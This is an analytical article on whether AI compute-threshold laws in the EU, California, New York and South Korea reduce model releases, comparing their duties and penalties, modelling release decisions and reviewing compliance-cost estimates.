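# Do compute thresholds make AI companies less willing to release models?

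## What are compute thresholds, and what do they require of AI companies?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law, for training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. If a company uses more than that amount, legal duties apply to the model or to the company. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed such laws since 2024. The laws target the largest general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents. Developers must notify a regulator or publish safety documents, test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents.

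A company can comply, but it can also delay the model, train a smaller one, keep it for its own staff or leave a country out of the launch. How tempting those alternatives are depends a good deal on which act triggers each duty, and on what a regulator can do to a company that ignores its duties.

### How legislators measure a model

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, step by step to fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of these chips would need a little over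 five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and about a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in the other three laws. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

A common approximation for a language model's training compute is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, exceeded the higher threshold, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs. It estimated the model's training compute at several times 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds represents roughly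 20 months of growth.

Legislators care about capability, since a model that can help someone write malware or design a pathogen is dangerous however it was made. But capability is hard to measure, and it can't be tested before the model exists. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. It also tracks capability reasonably well. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify the compute figure, and that it rises with the cost of training, so thresholds mostly exclude small firms.

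Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute thresholds have weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, and improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A threshold will also capture some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs. Existing laws largely follow this design.

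Regulators also have to decide which compute counts towards the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, asks developers in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. Safety testing and failed experiments don't count. Nor does training a "parent" model for distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, so a small model distilled from a very large one can stay under the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

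### Four laws compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. New York's law is final but takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Event that triggers the duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification: reaching the threshold, or knowing that the model will reach it. Most other duties: supply on the EU market, with risk work across the model's life | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
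| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Training, release and internal use, each with its own duty | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, send summaries of internal-use risks to the state, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
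| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with further tests of technology and risk | The system's training compute; duties run across its life cycle | Assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to safety incidents, report the results to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

### What the EU asks of a provider

The EU AI Act has a lower tier of requirements for "general-purpose" models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the Commission's published answers to questions on the Act, the provider of any such model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers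 that stay below 10^25 FLOP must still do all of this, apart from some exemptions for open-source models, so the 10^25 threshold only adds further requirements.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and classifies it as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model). The provider's first duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers book computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. Notification can therefore be due months before the model is ready for release.

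A provider may contest the classification by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards do not count as an argument, because a model with good safeguards still presents the underlying risk. As the best models improve, the developer of a modest model slightly above 10^25 has a better case. This route may matter more with time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

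Next, the provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act contains little detail on how to do this. Independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice with most of the detail, and a provider can follow it to demonstrate compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code confirms a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. It identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with acceptance criteria it defined in advance, and submits a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, before release. If the risks are unacceptable by those criteria, the company must not go ahead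 until it has reduced them.

The acceptance decision is the closest the EU rules come to requiring approval before release, and the company makes that decision itself. The Act does not require companies to wait for the Commission's approval before launching a model. The fixed deadlines are not demanding, at least for a developer that notifies the Commission at the start of a long training run. Testing and the acceptance decision are the steps that could plausibly hold back a release.

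After launch, a provider must continue to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Under the Code, it has two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure. It must also continue to protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering. The European Commission considers a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, a reportable incident.

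Companies may use their own methods instead of the Code, but they have to explain why those methods are adequate and can expect more questions. No company can yet be certain that it complies, because only compliance with harmonised standards, the EU's official technical norms, creates a legal presumption that a provider has met its obligations. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's staff keep up to date.

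### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) noted that a company can be punished solely for refusing to answer an information request.

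Article 93 of the Act gives the Commission its most direct power over the supply of models. The Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Before it does, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A request is enforceable, since Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply.

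The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger companies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same main training run as one model, so a product launched today under a new name may legally be an old model and still fall within the transition period. This matters when counting launches to judge the effect of the Act, because some of the products counted may not have to comply yet.

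### California, New York and South Korea

California's *SB 53* (2025), a transparency law, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

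A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, even before it releases a model. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

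SB 53 does not let any state body stop a model release. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and only large developers face this penalty. For a company with billions in revenue, the main risk is to its reputation.

New York's original bill was tougher than the final law, which is closer to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original bill covered models with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, whereas the final version adopts California's definitions. The official text from the New York State Senate contains the same $500 million revenue test as California's law. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of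 $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. New York kept some additions of its own, such as a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will enforce the law and issue rules. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains that fees on developers will fund the office.

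South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds tests of how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. The duties resemble a short version of the EU's list. A company that disobeys an order to correct a breach faces a fine of at most 30 million won. That is too small to influence the launch of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

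### What counts as a release

Release here means making a model available outside the company. Developers can host a model on their own servers, where users send it requests but never receive the model itself. They can also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot take back. Either can count as "placing on the market", the EU's term for first supplying a model in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. The European Commission's examples include a chatbot on a website, a mobile app, a programming interface and a download from a public repository. Open-weight developers are exempt from some paperwork, but they lose that exemption once their model crosses 10^25 FLOP.

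A company can also avoid the EU duties by releasing a model only outside the Union, because the duties depend on supply to the Union market. But if another firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the original developer becomes responsible under the Act unless it has excluded the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". SB 53 has no such geographical test. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, without mentioning where that party is.

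The remaining option is internal use, in which a company runs the model for its own research, coding or operations without offering it to anyone else. Some legal requirements can still apply, because California's quarterly summaries cover internal use and the EU treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market.

Companies withhold or delay models for many reasons, including data protection law, fear of misuse, chip shortages and commercial strategy. A missing or late model is therefore not in itself evidence against compute thresholds. The question is whether the duties tied to the thresholds lower the number of models that companies release, beyond the effect of those other reasons.

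## How could a duty on large models change the decision to release one?

A company with a finished model will release it in a market if that earns more than holding it back. As a formula, the company releases when

M − C − L − P > I

M is the margin the company expects to earn in that market. C is the cost of the duties that come with release, L is the loss from any delay, and P is the expected penalty. I is the extra value the company would get by keeping the model to itself. Each is an amount of money over the model's commercial life. Since I is normally zero or more, a release that meets this condition also covers its own costs.

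A compute threshold mainly affects C, L and P. Whether it changes the decision depends on how large those three are relative to M, which varies enormously between models.

### The five terms

The margin, M, is revenue minus the cost of serving users, which is mostly chips and electricity. M includes only the margin that the release adds, so if a new model mainly takes customers from the company's older model, M is the difference between the two models' margins. An open-weight model may earn nothing directly but still bring in recruits, reputation or customers for other services, and M should include a money value for these.

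C covers only the costs that the company could avoid by not releasing, which excludes a good part of the EU's list. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run, so by launch day the company has already paid for notification and any other early work. C also excludes the safety framework that California requires of large developers whether or not they release anything. It still includes the final evaluations, the report on the model and the reporting of incidents after launch.

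*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that process duties, such as registering a model with the government, have little downside, while rules that prevent certain deployments need careful cost-benefit analysis. The argument is convincing for registration but less so for the EU's duties, because a provider must also test the model and hold it back if the risks are unacceptable.

The loss from delay depends on how quickly models go out of date. If a successor will replace the model after twelve months, a one-month delay costs about a twelfth of the margin. The loss is smaller if customers keep paying for the company's previous model during the delay, and it is zero if the required tests run alongside work the company would have done anyway.

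The expected penalty is the probability of a fine multiplied by its size. In the EU, the maximum fine depends on the company's worldwide turnover, however little the model earns. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so a 1% chance of receiving it gives an expected penalty of €6 million. The realistic figure is lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the provision on fines, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider how serious and how long the breach was, keep the fine proportionate and take account of commitments made under a code of practice. The provider can respond before the decision, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For a company that makes an honest attempt to comply, the chance of a fine is probably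 small, though it isn't zero while the standards remain unsettled.

The last term, I, covers only the benefits of internal use that a company loses by releasing a model, because it can still use the model internally after release. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether companies would release models good enough to speed up AI research or keep them internal. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend on the company or other circumstances.

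The most common reason for keeping a model internal, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that release would help competitors. Ten researchers mentioned scarce compute, since a chip that serves customers can't run experiments. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six raised security or the risk that others would copy the model's abilities. As reasons to release, ten pointed to investors and the need for revenue, and a startup founder said that "holding a model back is expensive". The cost of legal duties was not among the three main reasons for keeping models internal. These are predictions from a small group (182 people were invited), so they help identify what belongs in I but can't establish how large it is.

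### Before training and after it

A company makes two decisions about a large model, often many months apart, and the same duty weighs differently on each.

Before training, the company weighs every cost when it chooses how large a model to build. Suppose a model above the threshold would cost €300 million to train and earn a margin of €320 million worldwide, and the duties in all markets would cost €25 million. The company would lose €5 million, so it would do better to train a smaller model or none.

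Now suppose the company has already trained the model. The €300 million is a sunk cost, which no decision can recover. Release brings in €320 million and costs €25 million, so the company releases. It would still release if a rival's launch had cut the expected margin to €50 million, although the project as a whole would then make a heavy loss.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, express the same point formally. In their model a developer first chooses how novel an algorithm to build, ℓ, and pays a development cost f(ℓ). It then decides whether to sell the algorithm to N households. Each user's benefit depends on u(ℓ), and σ²(ℓ) measures the expected harm. If the developer sells to everyone, its payoff is

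[u(ℓ) − σ²(ℓ)]N² − f(ℓ)

If the developer sells to no one, its payoff is −f(ℓ). It bears the development cost f(ℓ) whether or not it releases the model, so the cost cancels out of that decision, and the developer releases whenever u(ℓ) is at least as large as σ²(ℓ). The cost matters a great deal earlier, when the developer decides whether to build a model. If no level of novelty would earn back the cost, it builds nothing.

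A duty that a company can foresee should mostly affect which models it trains, because a developer that expected the duty to make release unprofitable would not have paid for the training run. Companies should therefore withhold finished models mainly because of surprises, such as bad test results, a stronger rival or a law passed after training has begun.

Developers also have more reason to train a smaller model if their planned run is only slightly above the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can get under the EU threshold by cutting compute by about a tenth, but one planning 5 × 10^25 would have to cut it by four-fifths and lose much of the model's capability. An effect on size would therefore show up as bunching, an excess of models just below the threshold.

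### A hypothetical company with three models

This hypothetical example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A company has finished three models, all above the EU threshold, and must decide which to release in the EU. The flagship would earn a margin of €400 million there in a year. A minor variant, such as one for a single profession, would earn €3 million. The third is an open-weight research model with no direct revenue. The duties cost €5 million. For now, the example leaves out delays, penalties and any gain from keeping a model internal.

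The table gives the result for one year, in millions of euros, under three ways of counting the €5 million.

| Model | EU margin | Each model bears its own €5 million | Equal shares of one €5 million | Extra cost only, once the flagship has paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 400 | 395 | 398.3 | 395 |
| Minor variant | 3 | −2 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Open-weight research model | 0 | −5 | −1.7 | 0 |

If each model needs its own €5 million of work, the company releases the flagship to the EU public and drops the variant. It releases the research model there only if it values the indirect benefits at more than €5 million.

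If the models share the cost equally, however, the variant makes a small profit and the research model needs only €1.7 million of indirect benefits. But equal shares are an accounting convention, and a sensible company would instead consider how much extra work each model requires. Once it has paid €5 million to release the flagship, it saves nothing by dropping a variant that requires no extra work. It should release such a variant even if the variant earned only €1 million, though an equal share of the cost would show it making a loss. If the research model also requires no extra work, it costs nothing to release, and any benefit is enough.

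EU law treats all versions from one main training run as a single model. This includes versions the provider fine-tunes for a specialised use, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. A variant fine-tuned from the flagship can therefore share most of the flagship's paperwork, although new abilities may need new tests. The variant remains worthwhile as long as those tests cost less than €3 million. An outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, and its duties then cover only the modification.

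By contrast, a company that trains a research model in its own run would have to pay the full €5 million for it. Publishing the weights would not avoid the duties, because the open-source exemptions end at 10^25 FLOP. The releases most at risk are therefore models trained separately, above the threshold, for little or no revenue. There are unlikely to be many of these, because a run of that size occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and few companies would do that for a model they expected to earn nothing.

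Delay, by contrast, is more expensive for the flagship than for the variant. The flagship earns about €1.1 million a day, so a five-day delay costs more than the duties do. A month's delay costs about €33 million, compared with €250,000 for the variant. The flagship's owner will care far more about how long the tests take than about what they cost. Even so, withholding the flagship would make sense only if the delay consumed nearly the whole year's margin.

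If the variant shares the flagship's costs, only the expected penalty could still make it not worth releasing. For this company, with a turnover of €20 billion, a 0.5% chance of the maximum fine is enough to cancel out a €3 million gain. A proportionate fine for a breach involving a minor product should be far below the maximum, but a cautious legal department might still advise against the release.

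### Six possible responses

A company that faces a duty has options besides releasing or withholding a model. The effect on the number of public models depends heavily on which option it picks.

| Response | What the company saves | What it gives up | Effect on public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | The risk of a penalty | The cost of the duties | None |
| Delay | The cost of rushed tests, and the risk of a penalty | Some weeks or months of margin | Same number, later |
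| Skip one market | The duties that depend on supply there | The margin in that market | One fewer there, same number worldwide |
| Train a smaller model | All duties above the threshold | The capability that extra compute would buy | Same number, but a less capable model |
| Keep the model internal | Many of the duties that depend on release | All revenue from outside users | One fewer everywhere |
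| Release and comply late | The cost of the duties for a while | Safety from fines and forced withdrawal | None, unless a regulator acts |

Companies can also delay a release in only one region. A developer might launch in the United States, finish its EU tests over the following months and then launch in Europe. A count of models available in Europe would leave this model out at first but include it a year later.

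A developer can skip a market more easily with a hosted model, because it can refuse users by country. Anyone can copy downloadable weights across a border, so an open-weight developer would have to rely on an explicit exclusion of the European Union or give up the release.

Keeping a model internal avoids some duties but not all. The European Commission notes that the EU AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an experimental model can escape most of the EU's duties. California's duties on internal use would still apply.

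A threshold can bring releases forward when its start date is known. The EU gives models released before its August 2025 cut-off extra time to comply, and Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* confirms that this transition period also covers the summaries of training data. A company with a nearly finished model that summer therefore had a reason to launch it before the cut-off.

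A company that unlawfully delays compliance saves money but risks a fine. If it saves €5 million by ignoring its duties and risks a fine of €600 million, it loses on average when the chance of the maximum fine exceeds 0.83%. For a small company whose fine can't exceed €15 million, the break-even chance is 33%. In South Korea, where fines are very small, most of the incentive to comply would have to come from concern for reputation and the wish to stay on good terms with the government.

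*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) formally models the choice to comply or stay away. Providers decide in advance whether to enter a regulated market that charges an entry fee. The regulator designs the rules so that providers who don't meet the requirements expect to lose by entering, and those who do meet them expect to gain. This works only if providers are rational and can predict how the regulator will treat them. A fixed fee will also keep out compliant providers whose markets are too small to justify paying it.

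### How a duty could increase releases

Besides imposing a cost, the duty could raise M or lower P enough to make a company more willing to release a model.

EU officials emphasise the benefit of legal certainty. Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, who said that certainty about the obligations helps companies "to innovate with confidence". She was promoting the Commission's own guidelines, so her statement describes their purpose and isn't evidence of their effect. The logic is still sound, because a company that doesn't know what a court will later consider negligent has to allow for a large P, and a clear list of duties lets it reduce that allowance. The guidelines provide only part of this certainty, because they don't bind providers and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

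Duties can make a release more profitable by increasing customers' trust, but this helps most with models that the company would have released anyway. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy a model that nobody has tested to a known standard, or may spend months on its own checks. If the duties produce documents that such customers accept, sales rise. In the example above, the flagship's duties would cover their own cost by raising its EU margin by 1.25%, which is quite plausible. The variant's margin would have to rise by two-thirds to cover a separate €5 million cost.

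A common rule can also protect careful companies from their rivals. A developer that tests for a month while a competitor launches at once may lose customers for good. If both must test, neither can get ahead by skipping the tests, so each loses less from the delay. This holds only if the competitor's model is above the threshold too.

Governments might go further and stop companies from keeping research-capable models to themselves, a possibility raised in seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues. None of the four laws obliges a company to offer a model to the public. They regulate models that companies choose to release or use.

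### What formal models add

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of AI regulation that include some of these choices. None of the models discussed here includes a compute threshold, but they are useful for showing how a rule changes a company's incentives, provided the company in the model can decline to release.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a regulator, a general-purpose producer and specialists who adapt the producer's technology. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the producer, the specialist or both. The producer and the specialist then agree how to divide the revenue. Next, the producer invests in safety and performance, and the specialist adds to what it receives. Revenue rises in proportion to quality, while the cost of an improvement rises with the square of its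 size. The simplest version of the model has one specialist and considers only safety.

Laufer and colleagues first show that a weak rule on the specialist alone can lower safety. In an example where every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the two sides split the revenue equally, the producer brings safety to 0.25 without a rule, and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose a rule then requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already achieved. The producer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must meet this floor regardless. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that every one-attribute game with these cost functions has some weak rule with this effect, provided both sides receive part of the revenue.

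Their second result supports regulating both sides. With the same numbers, a floor of 0.5 for the producer and 1 for the specialist doubles the final level of safety and raises each side's profit from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each side wants the other to invest more, but without the rule neither can rely on a promise to do so, because the specialist moves last and would do better to cut back. This result is the strongest theoretical reason to think that a duty could encourage companies to build and release models.

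This has a limit. Suppose both floors rise while the specialist's stays at twice the producer's. Once the producer's floor passes 1 and the specialist's passes 2, the costs exceed the revenue and the producer abstains. The producer makes this choice before investing anything, so abstaining means never building the technology. The model has no later stage at which the producer can withhold a finished product, so it applies to the decision before training and doesn't settle whether a trained model would be released.

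The same three researchers wrote *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* with Tori Qiu (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025). In it, a developer chooses how open to make a model whose performance is already fixed, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public). The regulator sets the level of openness that counts as "open-source" and charges the developer a fixed penalty, much like the €5 million in the example, if the model falls below that level.

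A mild rule may persuade the developer of a weak model to open it up, which may benefit both the developer and the specialists who adapt the model. A stricter rule may leave the model closed, with the developer paying the penalty. If the penalty and the required openness are both too high, the developer withdraws from the market. Withdrawal is a greater risk for weak models, because a fixed penalty takes a larger share of a small payoff. In two of the cases that Qiu and colleagues calculate, the developer's payoff without regulation is 0.047 for a weak model and 0.492 for one that starts ten times stronger.

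This result fits the lower tier of the EU Act better than the upper tier, because companies in the lower tier get a legal benefit for opening a model. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act gives a company no reason to open a model it would otherwise keep closed.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a reworked version of the 2023 paper, models a single developer that has already designed an algorithm. The model has two periods and N identical households. Users benefit from the algorithm, but its use may also harm everyone, and nobody knows by how much. The developer bears at most one household's share of that external harm and is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. In the first period, it can sell to everyone or run a limited test, which may reveal how harmful the algorithm is. In the second, it can sell to everyone or withdraw the algorithm.

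This developer withholds a finished algorithm when the price users would pay is less than the harm it expects to suffer itself, but it does so too rarely. Suppose that there are 100 households, that a user gains 10 units from a licence after allowing for any harm to that user, and that everyone agrees about the risks. A developer that bears one household's share of the harm would sell as long as each licence did no more than 10 units of harm to each household. If we count the harm to all 100 households and the developer, the socially acceptable limit is about 0.1 units per household.

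A tax on actual harm would correct this if developers and society held the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases anyway. A tax tailored to the developer's beliefs would work, but a developer could reduce its tax bill by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend direct control in two stages. The regulator first permits full release or limits the number of test users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve wider release or order withdrawal. They regard Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example of such a test.

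In the 2023 version, the developer also chose how novel an algorithm to build. Approval alone was not enough because developers still created algorithms that were too risky, so Guerreiro and colleagues favoured compulsory testing combined with liability for harm. The later version begins with a finished algorithm, so that problem can't arise. The choice of policy therefore depends on whether the model includes the company's decision about what to build or only its decision about whether to release it.

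The two-stage policy can only reduce releases, since it caps how many people may use the algorithm. In the model, this is an improvement because the regulator estimates that the releases it stops would do more harm than good. The policy is also stricter than any of the four laws, none of which requires approval before launch.

In their 2026 model, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test has no fixed cost, although that is the cost that matters most for minor AI models. They acknowledge in a footnote that adding a fixed cost would create a range of algorithms that the developer neither tests nor releases. The €3 million variant is in much the same position when the whole €5 million cost falls on it.

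## How large are the costs that a threshold adds?

The EU's duties probably cost a company around €1 million in direct work for each new model above 10^25 FLOP, while the model itself costs tens or hundreds of millions to develop. The €1 million figure is rough and rests largely on a 2023 calculation made before the law was final. It also leaves out waiting time, disclosure and legal uncertainty, which are harder to estimate and could easily cost more.

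### The Future Society's estimate

The most detailed public estimate appears to be in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. It calculated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. The article would have required every provider of a "foundation model", whatever its size, to test the model with independent experts, document it and run a quality management system. The estimate includes only work that The Future Society thought companies would not otherwise do. The euro totals in the table are the sums of the estimate's cost items.

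| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment per model | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Published share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| About 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
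| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that a company would assign five extra people for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP internally. Three would be legal or operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on about €425,000, the highest advertised salary The Future Society could find. It also assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the work by a third.

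A one-month external evaluation costs about €92,000. This pays for ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, company staff to support them, and €30,000 in fixed fees. Some models will fail and need a second round, so The Future Society multiplied the cost by the expected number of rounds, which rises from 1.1 at 10^24 FLOP to 1.9 at 10^26. It also assumed that a round at 10^26 would take three months. The figure for documents and quality management comes from the European Commission's 2021 estimate for "high-risk" AI systems, a different class of product, and doesn't vary with model size.

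The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, although a company can reuse them for its next model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs only "tens of millions of Euros". If the training run cost €40 million, the same compliance work would cost about 2.5% of that.

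The Future Society called its estimate an upper bound because Article 28b was the strictest text under negotiation. That is doubtful under the current rules, because the estimate's three items leave out incident reporting and most security work. But EU law also requires some of the documentation from companies with smaller general-purpose models, so the compute threshold adds less than the full €360,000. The Future Society used its result to argue for stricter rules, though many of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, raise the estimated cost.

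### Estimates in staff and hours

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the final Code of Practice or for California's SB 53. The later estimates cover drafts and proposals, and most are given in working time.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, assessed the Code's rules for systemic-risk models in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He concluded that big companies would need at most one additional programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply. He allowed that the number might be higher, but "certainly not several dozen". At The Future Society's salaries, those three people would cost about €825,000 a year for the whole company, and three dozen would cost about €10 million a year.

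Brundage assumed that the company already made reasonable efforts to assess and reduce major risks, so a newcomer would need more people. He also found one requirement that even a big company would struggle to meet. For the highest risks, the draft called for the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's full abilities during tests to average 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project, which might be its next flagship model, with hundreds of people working on it. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed all such numerical indicators, so the 75% figure no longer applies.

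In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. It estimated that zero to 15 companies would have to report, and that the burden would total 5,000 hours a year across all of them. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided those hours among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. If only five companies shared the same total, each would spend 1,000 hours.

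Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, also asked three chatbots to estimate the burden of the proposed reporting rule. Their first-year answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, and he called all the estimates in his article "heroic". In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he used a similar method for New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill, and reported 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These numbers deserve little weight, because the chatbots differed fourfold on the simpler reporting rule. The bill also required regular third-party audits, which the final law does not. Still, even the highest figure from Rinehart, a critic of the legislation, comes to only about $1.1 million at $395 an hour, the most expensive contract rate in his earlier article.

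### Comparing the cost with revenue

A company deciding whether to train a model can sensibly measure the added cost as a share of investment, because it has not yet spent either sum. An extra 0.42% would rarely lead it to cancel the project. Once the model exists, the company should instead compare the added cost with the margin from releasing the model. A cost of €1 million is tiny beside an investment of €234 million, but it could exceed what a specialised model would earn in Europe.

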